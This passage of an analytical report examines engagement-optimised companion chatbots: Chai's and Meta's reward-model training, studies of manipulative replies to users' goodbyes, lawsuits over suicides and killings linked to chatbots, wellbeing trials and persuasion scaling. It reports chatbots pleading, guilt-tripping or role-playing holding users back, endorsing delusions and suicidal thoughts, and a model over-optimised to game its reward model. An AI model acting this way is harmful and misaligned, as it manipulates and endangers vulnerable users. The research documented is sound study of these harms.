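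### What the live tests found

Irvine and colleagues tested the method by randomly assigning Chai's users to the same chatbot with or without a reward model. A reward model trained on 12 million continuation labels lengthened conversations by about 51%, compared with about 21% for one trained on the same number of regeneration labels. The largest gain in the detailed results was 54%, from combining a reward model with a differently fine-tuned GPT-J, although the paper's abstract mentions gains of "up to 70%".

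A separate test measured retention, the share of users who come back, by following new users for 30 days. The best reward model predicted both that the user would write back (continuation) and that they would not ask for another reply (regeneration). It raised retention at day 30 by 30%, give or take 4.5 points, and lengthened conversations by 17%. Predicting continuation alone lengthened conversations the most (24%) but raised retention the least (12%). Predicting regeneration alone lengthened conversations by only 4% but raised retention by 25%. Regenerations fell by 8% to 9% with all three models, so they do not explain the difference in retention.

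Explicit ratings were much less useful. A reward model that favored four-star replies lengthened conversations by 1.2%, within the margin of error. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the top rating was a poor predictor of which replies would keep them talking.

More labelled data also helped more than a larger reward model. Ten times as many labelled examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times larger added about 5. A popular app with a small model may therefore be better placed to lengthen conversations than a new competitor with a large one, because it has more users to learn from. Compute-based frontier thresholds do not measure that advantage.

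The company ran these tests on its own product, and the manuscript still has placeholders for a few numbers. But the groups were large and random, so there is little reason to doubt that the method changed how much people used the app.

### Training the chat model to hold users

In May 2023 Chai also used the scores to retrain the chat model itself, through a form of reinforcement learning called proximal policy optimisation. The model generates replies, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Chai wrote in its timeline that the purpose was to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". In June it introduced a larger reward model, trained on 100 million user signals to reduce regenerations and lengthen sessions.

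Chai credits two later training methods with raising engagement by 20% and 15%. It reports a 10% gain from the move to 13 billion parameters, and a 25% rise in both revenue and screen time from the 235-billion-parameter models. Chai does not explain how it measured engagement, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but they suggest that tuning has helped about as much as size. Chai's goal has not changed much. When it began training the larger models in November 2025, it said it aimed to increase "user revenue and screentime".

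The engineering podcast Latent Space reported that Chai, then a company of 11 people with 1.4 million daily users, had also cut its live tests from three or four weeks to three or four hours and was deploying more than 100 models a week. If an outside review of one model took a month, Chai could have deployed some 400 others in that time.

Character.AI has taken a similar approach with open-weight models. In *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* (Pinkston, 2025), the company reports that newly tuned models increased time on the platform by 22% and sessions by 13%, and that users rated 60% more messages as positive. Tuning can also go wrong. In 2026, the company replaced several of its models with one called PipSqueak 2, and 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* quotes many complaints, including one from a user who wrote,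 "I'm no longer addicted, I guess."

Meta's method relies more on human judgement. Nie and colleagues asked trained annotators to choose the more engaging of two replies, and used these choices as the main training signal. They relied less on signals from real users, such as whether someone wrote again within ten minutes, because these were noisy. Before the public launch in July 2024, annotators preferred Meta's 70-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading general model of the time, in 46% of comparisons, up from 37% for an earlier version.

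After the launch, Meta tested eight new versions on randomly chosen users for a week each. It measured breadth, the average share of the test period in which people used the characters, and depth, the amount of use among those who used them at all. Seven versions increased both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. The researchers had optimized the eighth too heavily for the reward model's scores. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored that version's replies higher 71% of the time, yet depth fell by 2.9%. The chat model had learned to produce replies that scored well but that people did not enjoy more. Meta has since treated a rate above 65% as a warning sign.

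### Replies to users who say goodbye

The effects of this kind of tuning may be visible when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye to chatbots in 11% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones. An app can therefore often tell when a user is about to leave.

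The researchers then tested six apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded 200 answers to these farewells from each app. Two people independently judged whether each answer used emotional manipulation, and they agreed almost every time. The manipulative answers included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, claims that the character would suffer, hints at something the user would miss, and role-play in which the character physically held the user back.

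PolyBuzz had the highest rate, at 59% of farewells, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' wellbeing, had a rate of zero. The six apps averaged 31%, or 37.4% without Flourish.

Of the six apps, Chai has the best-documented training to keep sessions going, yet it used these tactics least among the five commercial companion apps, so the rates are hard to explain by such training alone. Clingy replies can also come from the fiction in a model's training data or from how a user has written a character. De Freitas and colleagues see the replies as a product of design, and Flourish's record suggests that a company can avoid them. But the rates do not measure how hard each company trains its models for engagement.

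To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4. The participants then said goodbye, received one of six fixed replies, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. After a neutral reply, they stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. After the other four manipulative replies, they stayed for an average of 42 to 63 seconds.

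The relative effect is large because almost nobody stays after a neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic kept users for less than another minute and a half. The result is still instructive because a much weaker chatbot could have displayed the same decisive sentence. The researchers had written that sentence into the software in advance, and GPT-4 contributed only the conversation around it.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other tactics. Participants did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In about three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative answer, the user repeated the wish to leave. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15.

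In a final study, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app. Those who saw a character plead or grab the user's arm were much more likely than others to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it. Those who saw the hint at a secret, the tactic that had kept people longest, rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but were no more likely to say they would leave the app or criticise it. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to give it up.

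### Pressure outside the conversation

Rauh and colleagues also told the characters in the five apps they tested that they were about to cancel the subscription and delete the app. Nomi's character answered, "Wait, please don't go!" Replika's asked why, and HiWaifu's made the user feel slightly guilty and then walked away. The team sent this message only once to each app, so the replies don't show how often the characters respond this way.

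The study's main evidence is about the interface. Besides the misleading and missing information, the researchers counted 100 cases in which an app arranged the user's choices to its own advantage. About half made some options more prominent than others, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for their first visit each day, and all three assign levels to the user's "relationship" with a character, which can unlock more intimacy. When a researcher using Paradot tapped to see the memories a character had supposedly formed, the app showed an offer to upgrade instead.

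Of the 171 features the team recorded that make a character seem human, 84 were in text or other output from the model, 67 were in the interface, and the source of the other 20 was unclear. An app could therefore replace its model and still keep many of these features.

The researchers saw only what a new user sees in the first days, and some of their judgements were close calls. They did not measure how any of these features affected people.

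### Longer use and harm

Long sessions are at most a possible cause of harm, not harm in themselves. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as harmful if people end up worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The paper suggests that training for engagement can give companions harmful traits, which reduce users' autonomy or weaken their relationships with other people. It presents these links as hypotheses for others to test.

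By that definition, the engagement figures leave the main question open. A lonely person who talks to a character for 50% longer may be losing sleep, or may be having a better evening than they otherwise would. Some effects of Chai's reward model look like ordinary product improvement, since users asked for fewer replacement replies and came back more often. De Freitas and other colleagues had earlier found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness.

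The farewell experiment comes closer to showing harm, because people stayed after saying they wanted to leave and did not enjoy it more. Knox and colleagues distinguish between serving what a person wants in the moment and what they would want on reflection, as when a smoker who is trying to quit asks for a cigarette. A reward model that learns from the next message is trained only on what the person wants in the moment. Still, a lost minute is a very small harm, and the experiment cannot show what happens to someone who meets the same tactic every night for a year.

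The companies are in the best position to find out whether engagement optimisation harms users. In Chai's 30-day test, researchers randomly assigned new users to a chatbot with or without engagement optimisation, with at least 10,000 users in each group. The test measured retention, but a few questions at the end about sleep, loneliness and time with friends would have let the researchers measure harm too.

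## What harm has been recorded, and which models were involved?

The earliest deaths and violent acts publicly linked to chatbots involved companion apps running on small models. Since 2025, most new cases have involved ChatGPT, a general assistant whose main models are above the EU threshold. Most information about these cases comes from relatives, their lawyers and journalists. As of early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled that a chatbot caused a death.

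### Chai and Replika

In March 2023 a Belgian widow told the newspaper *La Libre* that her husband, a father in his thirties, had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a character on Chai. He had become severely anxious about climate change, and she believed he would still be alive if he had never used the app. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello write in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that the exchanges reinforced his suicidal thoughts. There is no publicly known lawsuit or official finding on the app's role. Chai was then running a version of GPT-J, a model trained with nearly 700 times less compute than the EU threshold.

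On 25 December 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he had gone with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika character he regarded as his girlfriend. When he described his plan, the character replied that it was "very wise". Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, starting in a psychiatric hospital.

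Prosecutors put the messages before the court, so there is little doubt about what the character wrote, but the character's effect on Chail is less certain. He was psychotic at the time, and he had applied for jobs that might bring him near the royal family before he opened his Replika account that December. The character encouraged a plan that he had probably already begun to form.

Replika's maker has not published the model's training compute, but the date implies that it was below 10²⁵ FLOP. No language model publicly known at the end of 2021 had reached that level, and GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

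### Character.AI

Two teenagers died by suicide after using Character.AI: Juliana Peralta, 13, from Colorado, in November 2023, and Sewell Setzer III, 14, from Florida, in February 2024. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024, alleging that he had withdrawn from his family during months of romantic conversation with a character, and that the app had no way to alert an adult when a child expressed thoughts of self-harm. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* reports that Peralta died after sexually explicit conversations with the company's chatbots.

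Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) describes a group of three complaints filed in September 2025, including those from Colorado. Other families alleged that the app gave their children sexual content or encouraged self-harm and violence.

Garcia's case came closest to a trial. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of her claims and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, CNN) reports that in January 2026 Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others. *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (AFP, 2026) reports that the suits came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the settlements still needed court approval.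 The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. The terms are confidential. A settlement is not an admission of fault, so the central allegation remains undecided.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Three days later, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced that 40 attorneys general had raised concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices and asked for protections in any sale (*Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). On 2 December, the company named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which bid more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will keep the app running but will not receive the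 accounts of users under 18. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

Nobody outside the company knows which models Setzer and Peralta talked to. Character.AI was still training its own, the largest of which had 110 billion parameters. If the company had used 2 trillion training tokens, as Meta did for Llama 2 in 2023, the compute would have been

6 × (110 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

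or about an eighth of the EU threshold. The model would have needed more than seven times as much text to cross the line, so it was probably below it.

### Adam Raine and the Connecticut killing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, informed him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. They also argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since it already blocked users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

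OpenAI denies that it caused the death. In its November 2025 court response, it argued that Raine had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Both sides' accounts of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and give a dangerous answer later. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

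On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, at her home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. He believed that she was spying on him and trying to poison him. He had discussed these delusions with ChatGPT, which appears to have agreed that his fears were justified, and had posted some of the exchanges online.

The two deaths led to separate lawsuits. The state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of Adams, while the federal case, which Soelberg's estate filed in December 2025, concerns whether it contributed to his suicide (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). OpenAI sought to halt the federal case because the two overlapped. In April 2026 a federal judge refused, ruling only on whether the two courts could proceed at once (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal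 claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

Raine and Soelberg both used GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that its predecessor, GPT-4, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. GPT-4o is therefore very likely above the EU threshold. Raine's death is not evidence of whether threshold duties work, because neither the EU's duties for the largest models nor California's SB 53 had taken effect when he died.

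### The lawsuits of 2026

Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge brought together 12 or 13 state lawsuits over ChatGPT (reports differ on the number) so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. They include the Raine and Adams cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product that reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August a judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). None of the cases had gone to trial by early December.

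In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after about three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His lawyers say he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If the evidence supports these claims, OpenAI would find it harder to point to an earlier illness, which it did in Raine's case. The plaintiffs in the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived what their lawyers describe as psychosis that ChatGPT induced over several months.

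Several other lawsuits concern suicide or mania. A mother sued OpenAI over the death of her daughter, who had confided in ChatGPT on the night she died (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). A lawsuit against Google alleges that its assistant, Gemini, drove a man to suicide (Reuters, March 2026, republished by the news site Stuff).

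In other cases, the victim may never have used the chatbot. A woman alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. In her complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she says he could not have produced such documents so quickly without the chatbot. Another woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

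The deadliest incident is the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, five of them children, and then herself. Edelson (2026), a law firm that represents affected families, says that OpenAI's systems had flagged her account for violent content months earlier and that about a dozen employees had seen an imminent risk of serious harm. The families allege that managers overruled a recommendation to tell the police and only closed the account, and that she then opened another. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman has publicly apologised. The complaint is mainly about how the company handled a warning, and would be much the same if the model had been smaller.

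### Fifteen incidents and their models

| Incident | Product and model | Compared with the EU threshold | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaswant Singh Chail, 2021 | Replika, undisclosed model | Below, judging by the date | Chail convicted; no ruling on the app |
| Belgian man, 2023 | Chai, version of GPT-J | Nearly 700 times below | No known lawsuit |
| Juliana Peralta, 2023 | Character.AI, undisclosed model | Probably below | Settlement agreed |
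| Sewell Setzer III, 2024 | Character.AI, undisclosed model | Probably below | Settlement agreed |
| Adam Raine, 2025 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | Very likely above | State suit, no trial yet |
| Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg, 2025 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | Very likely above | State and federal suits, no trial yet |
| Florida State University shooting, 2025 | ChatGPT | Probably above | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
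| Tumbler Ridge shooting, 2026 | ChatGPT | Probably above | No reported verdict |
| Man's suicide, suit filed by March 2026 | Gemini | Probably above | No reported verdict |
| Six other suits of 2026 (stalking, two suicides, one suicide attempt, two cases of alleged psychosis) | ChatGPT, including GPT-4o | Probably above | No reported verdict |

Four of the fifteen incidents involved companion apps (Character.AI twice, Replika and Chai once each), all running models that were certainly or probably below the threshold. The other eleven involved general assistants, whose main models are probably above it. The coordinated proceeding in San Francisco contains about ten more cases, also over ChatGPT. It is often unclear which model was involved, because many of the public accounts do not name one and because ChatGPT has at times switched free users to a smaller model once they reached a usage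 limit.

The record therefore shows that small models do not cause most of the harm that reaches the courts, and that serious harm does not require a frontier model. GPT-J was a weak model even in 2023, but the allegations about the Chai character closely resemble those about GPT-4o two years later.

We cannot tell from this tally which kind of product is more dangerous per user. Setzer and Peralta used Character.AI, while Raine and Habib used ChatGPT, which had more than six times as many teenage users in Faverio and Sidoti's survey. Two deaths on each product would suggest a higher rate on Character.AI, but the numbers are far too small to rely on. Lawyers also have good reason to sue a company as rich as OpenAI rather than a small one that might be unable to pay.

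*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026), a wider search of the news, found a similar pattern in 71 articles describing 36 separate cases. Journalists named ChatGPT and Character.AI most often. Suicide was the outcome in more than half of the cases with enough detail to classify, and psychiatric hospitalisation was the next most common. Milder harms, such as increased loneliness or poor sleep, are unlikely to make the news.

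### How many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide?

In October 2025 OpenAI published its own estimates of how often users showed signs of serious distress. In a given week, it said, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had around 800 million weekly users:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million people a week

News reports in December 2026 gave a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, for which the same rate would mean 1.8 million people. Fraser and colleagues describe the 0.15% as a share of interactions, but OpenAI gave it as a share of users. OpenAI's figure for messages was 0.05%, which also included implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

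OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The second figure amounts to more than a million people, which suggests that many users can become strongly attached to an assistant that isn't sold as a companion. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the estimates could change with its methods.

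These numbers measure how many people in distress use a chatbot, but not how many it harms. Many of those people would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have received a reply that helped. To estimate harm, a researcher would need to know how the chatbot answered, what the person did next, and what the person would have done without the chatbot.

OpenAI's tests measure only how the chatbot answered. On test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the company scored an updated GPT-5 model at 91% compliance with its standards, up from 77% for the previous version. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would be wrong, because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty. But the scores show that one of the most capable models of the time still gave unsafe replies, and that further training reduced them.

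How many people a model reaches still matters to a regulator. A fault that affects one distressed conversation in a thousand would affect about 1,200 people a week on ChatGPT in 2025, but one or two a week on an app with a million users and the same rate of distress.

### What trials have found

In several trials, researchers randomly assigned participants to different chatbots. This avoids the main weakness of surveys, that lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot.

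*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants either typed or spoke with one of two ChatGPT voices, one neutral and the other more expressive. Some discussed a personal question each day, some a practical one, and others whatever they liked. At the end, the researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

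The first version of the paper reported that voice users did slightly better than text users, but that this advantage faded with heavy use. In the revised version, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, whichever condition they were in.

The trial did not randomly assign how long participants talked to the chatbot, so the second result does not prove that heavy use makes people lonely, although news reports often took it as proof. A participant who became lonelier for another reason, such as a break-up, might have turned to the chatbot more often. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could compare different ways of using ChatGPT but could not show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

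*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or, as a control, playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a moderate or larger effect, of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. The result suggests that this amount of use does not cause large harms to typical adults over three weeks, but the study could easily have missed a smaller average effect or a severe effect on one person in a hundred.

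A larger set of trials suggests that design influences attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) tested versions of a model whose internal activity had been adjusted to make them more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The trials involved 3,532 participants and up to four weeks of use. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over time, but their attachment grew, as did their intention to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use did not detectably improve psychological or social health.

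This is stronger evidence about attachment than the comparison of heavy and light users in the OpenAI and MIT trial, because here the researchers controlled how the model behaved. It also fits the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, in which people stayed without enjoying themselves more. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, so a somewhat clingy companion may keep people more attached than an extremely clingy one.

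### Benefits

Other experiments have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that a 15-minute conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a further week-long study, people felt less lonely after each day's conversation. The main reason seemed to be that they felt heard. But people could feel better right after each conversation and still become more isolated over a year, which a week-long study is too short to detect.

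Some users credit a companion app with saving their lives. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them (3%) said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide or acting on such thoughts. These students had chosen the app and kept using it, so people it had failed or harmed were less likely to be in the sample. Like the families' accounts of harm, their reports are sincere testimony about one person, with no way to check what would otherwise have happened. GPT-3 was trained with about 30 times less compute than the EU threshold, so if models well below the threshold can harm people, they can probably help them too.

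The largest measured benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot built as a treatment. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested it in a trial of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, its users' depression symptoms had fallen by 51% on average, and the advantage over people on a waiting list was around 0.85 to 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect. That advantage includes the benefit of getting any attention at all. Clinicians also monitored the conversations and could step in, which no ordinary companion app offers.

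Surveys of companion users are less encouraging. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang et al., 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI. People with fewer close relationships were more likely to use it for companionship, and people who used it for companionship had lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively and disclosed a lot. The survey cannot separate the app's effect from the effect of the loneliness that led people to it. But these lonely users are probably much more like the users in the lawsuits than the average trial participant, who talked to a chatbot for a few minutes a day at a researcher's request.

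Users can also be hurt when their attachment to a companion ends. Knox and colleagues cite Replika users who felt guilt and shame at the thought of deleting or neglecting a companion, and they list a companion's vulnerability to its company's decisions as a separate harmful trait. Character.AI's users learned they might lose their companions in October 2026, when the company said it would wind down the platform if no sale went through, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

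### What can be said about cause

Chung and colleagues conclude that media reports cannot establish causation. Journalists hear about a chatbot when a family finds the messages, and they are more likely to publish the story when the victim is young and the messages are shocking. The reports may also understate the problem. Fraser and colleagues point out that coroners and doctors rarely ask whether someone had been talking to a chatbot. It is hard to say which bias is stronger.

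The missing base rate is an even larger obstacle. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If that rate applied to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025, then

0.00009 × 800,000,000 = 72,000 deaths a year

would occur among them even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of those people would have discussed suicide with it shortly before they died. A 1% rise in the rate would mean 720 more deaths a year, and a 1% fall would mean 720 fewer. A few dozen lawsuits and news stories cannot tell us which of these is happening, or whether either is.

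Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* says there is no reliable estimate of how often AI-related harm occurs, but notes that early warnings in medicine often come from case reports, as they did with thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. The comparison supports taking the cases seriously, but it is weaker as an argument that chatbots caused the harm. Thalidomide's limb defects were otherwise extremely rare, so a cluster of them stood out at once. Suicide is much more common and ChatGPT is widely used, so many people who die by suicide will have used ChatGPT even if it played no part in their deaths.

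Chat records can show what the statistics cannot, such as a chatbot agreeing that a man's mother is poisoning him or discouraging a boy from speaking to his parents. They document the dangerous reply, whatever its effect. Fraser and colleagues call the incidents "sentinel events", which do not prove a general causal link but reveal plausible ways serious harm can happen. The recurring features are intense emotional conversations, replies that reinforce harmful beliefs, and the lack of any effective interruption or referral to a human. Courts can act on such evidence, since a plaintiff in California generally has to show that a product was a substantial factor in the harm, not its only cause.

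There is fairly good evidence that chatbots have given dangerous replies to people in crisis, and that design choices can increase attachment. Such replies plausibly contributed to some of the deaths. Nobody has shown whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of suicides, or whether companion apps do more harm per user than general assistants.

None of the trials described here compared a small model with a large one, so they do not show whether more training compute makes dependence more likely. They also enrolled adults, while many of the best-known cases involve people under 18. A trial that assigned lonely 14-year-olds to a simulated romance would be unethical. A company could instead test a safer design, such as a nightly time limit, on half of its teenage users and compare their sleep and distress with those of the other half. No companion company is known to have published such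 a test.

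## Do larger models manipulate people more?

Larger models are somewhat more persuasive than smaller ones, but the gain is gradual, and a model's later training and instructions often matter more. No published experiment shows manipulation rising steeply near 10²⁵ FLOP. In tests with simulated teenagers in crisis, companion apps did far worse than general assistants, whose main models are usually larger.

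If manipulation rose steeply with compute, a compute threshold would catch the most manipulative models, even though legislators chose it to address other dangers. Some of the relevant studies test whether a single written message changes a reader's opinion, some test whether a conversation does, and some test how a chatbot responds to a person in danger. A chatbot that argues badly about tax policy may still encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts. Studies also differ in whether they measure what a model can do when told to persuade or what it tends to do without being told. Company thresholds for manipulation are based on ability, although a lonely user is affected by what the model tends to do.

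### Persuasion by a single message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten US political issues. Of 25,982 American adults, some read a model's message, some read a human's and some read nothing. They all then rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. The open-weight models had all received the same further training, to make the effect of size easier to see.

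A message from a model of average size in the sample, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so ten times as many parameters added

1.26 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9 points

On that line, going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters brings the same gain as going from 70 billion to 700 billion.

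Even this probably overstates the advantage of the largest models. In direct comparisons, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, which have 7 and 13 billion parameters, were about as persuasive as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of the time. Training Qwen1.5-7B took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one-sixtieth of the EU threshold.

The weakest models often wrote incoherent text or strayed from the topic. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for this, size no longer had a significant effect. The leading models already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance, so larger models could not improve on either. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, it is sensible to think that a model has to be good enough to write a clear argument and that extra size helps little beyond that point.

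Some evidence does suggest that larger models are more persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which Claude 3 wrote more persuasive arguments than the compact Claude Instant 1.2. But those two models differed in age and training as well as size.

### Persuasion in conversation

Companion apps work through conversation, which persuades people more than a single message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

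Across all the models, ten times the training compute added 1.59 points of persuasion. For two models with training compute C₁ and C₂, the expected difference is therefore

1.59 × log₁₀(C₂ / C₁) points

The formula predicts a gap of only 0.14 points between a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which falls below the EU threshold, and one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵, which falls above it. It predicts a gap of about 1.4 points between Qwen3-235B, which Chai probably uses, and GPT-4o, which was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size and had different later training were 3.5 points apart.

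The study's other estimates show how many things besides size affect persuasion:

| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| 10 times the training compute | 1.6 points |
| 100 times the training compute | 3.2 points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 points |
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to persuade | 2.3 points |
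| Reward model choosing replies, open-weight Llama models | 2.3 points |
| Reward model choosing replies, companies' own finished models | 0.6 points |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 points |

Among models that companies had finished training in their own ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The newer GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1, although GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are estimated to have used about five and twelve times as much training compute as GPT-4o.

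The result most often cited against compute thresholds concerns Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that took 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The researchers used best-of-N selection, as Chai does. Llama generated at least 12 replies at each turn, and a reward model trained for the task picked the most persuasive. Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

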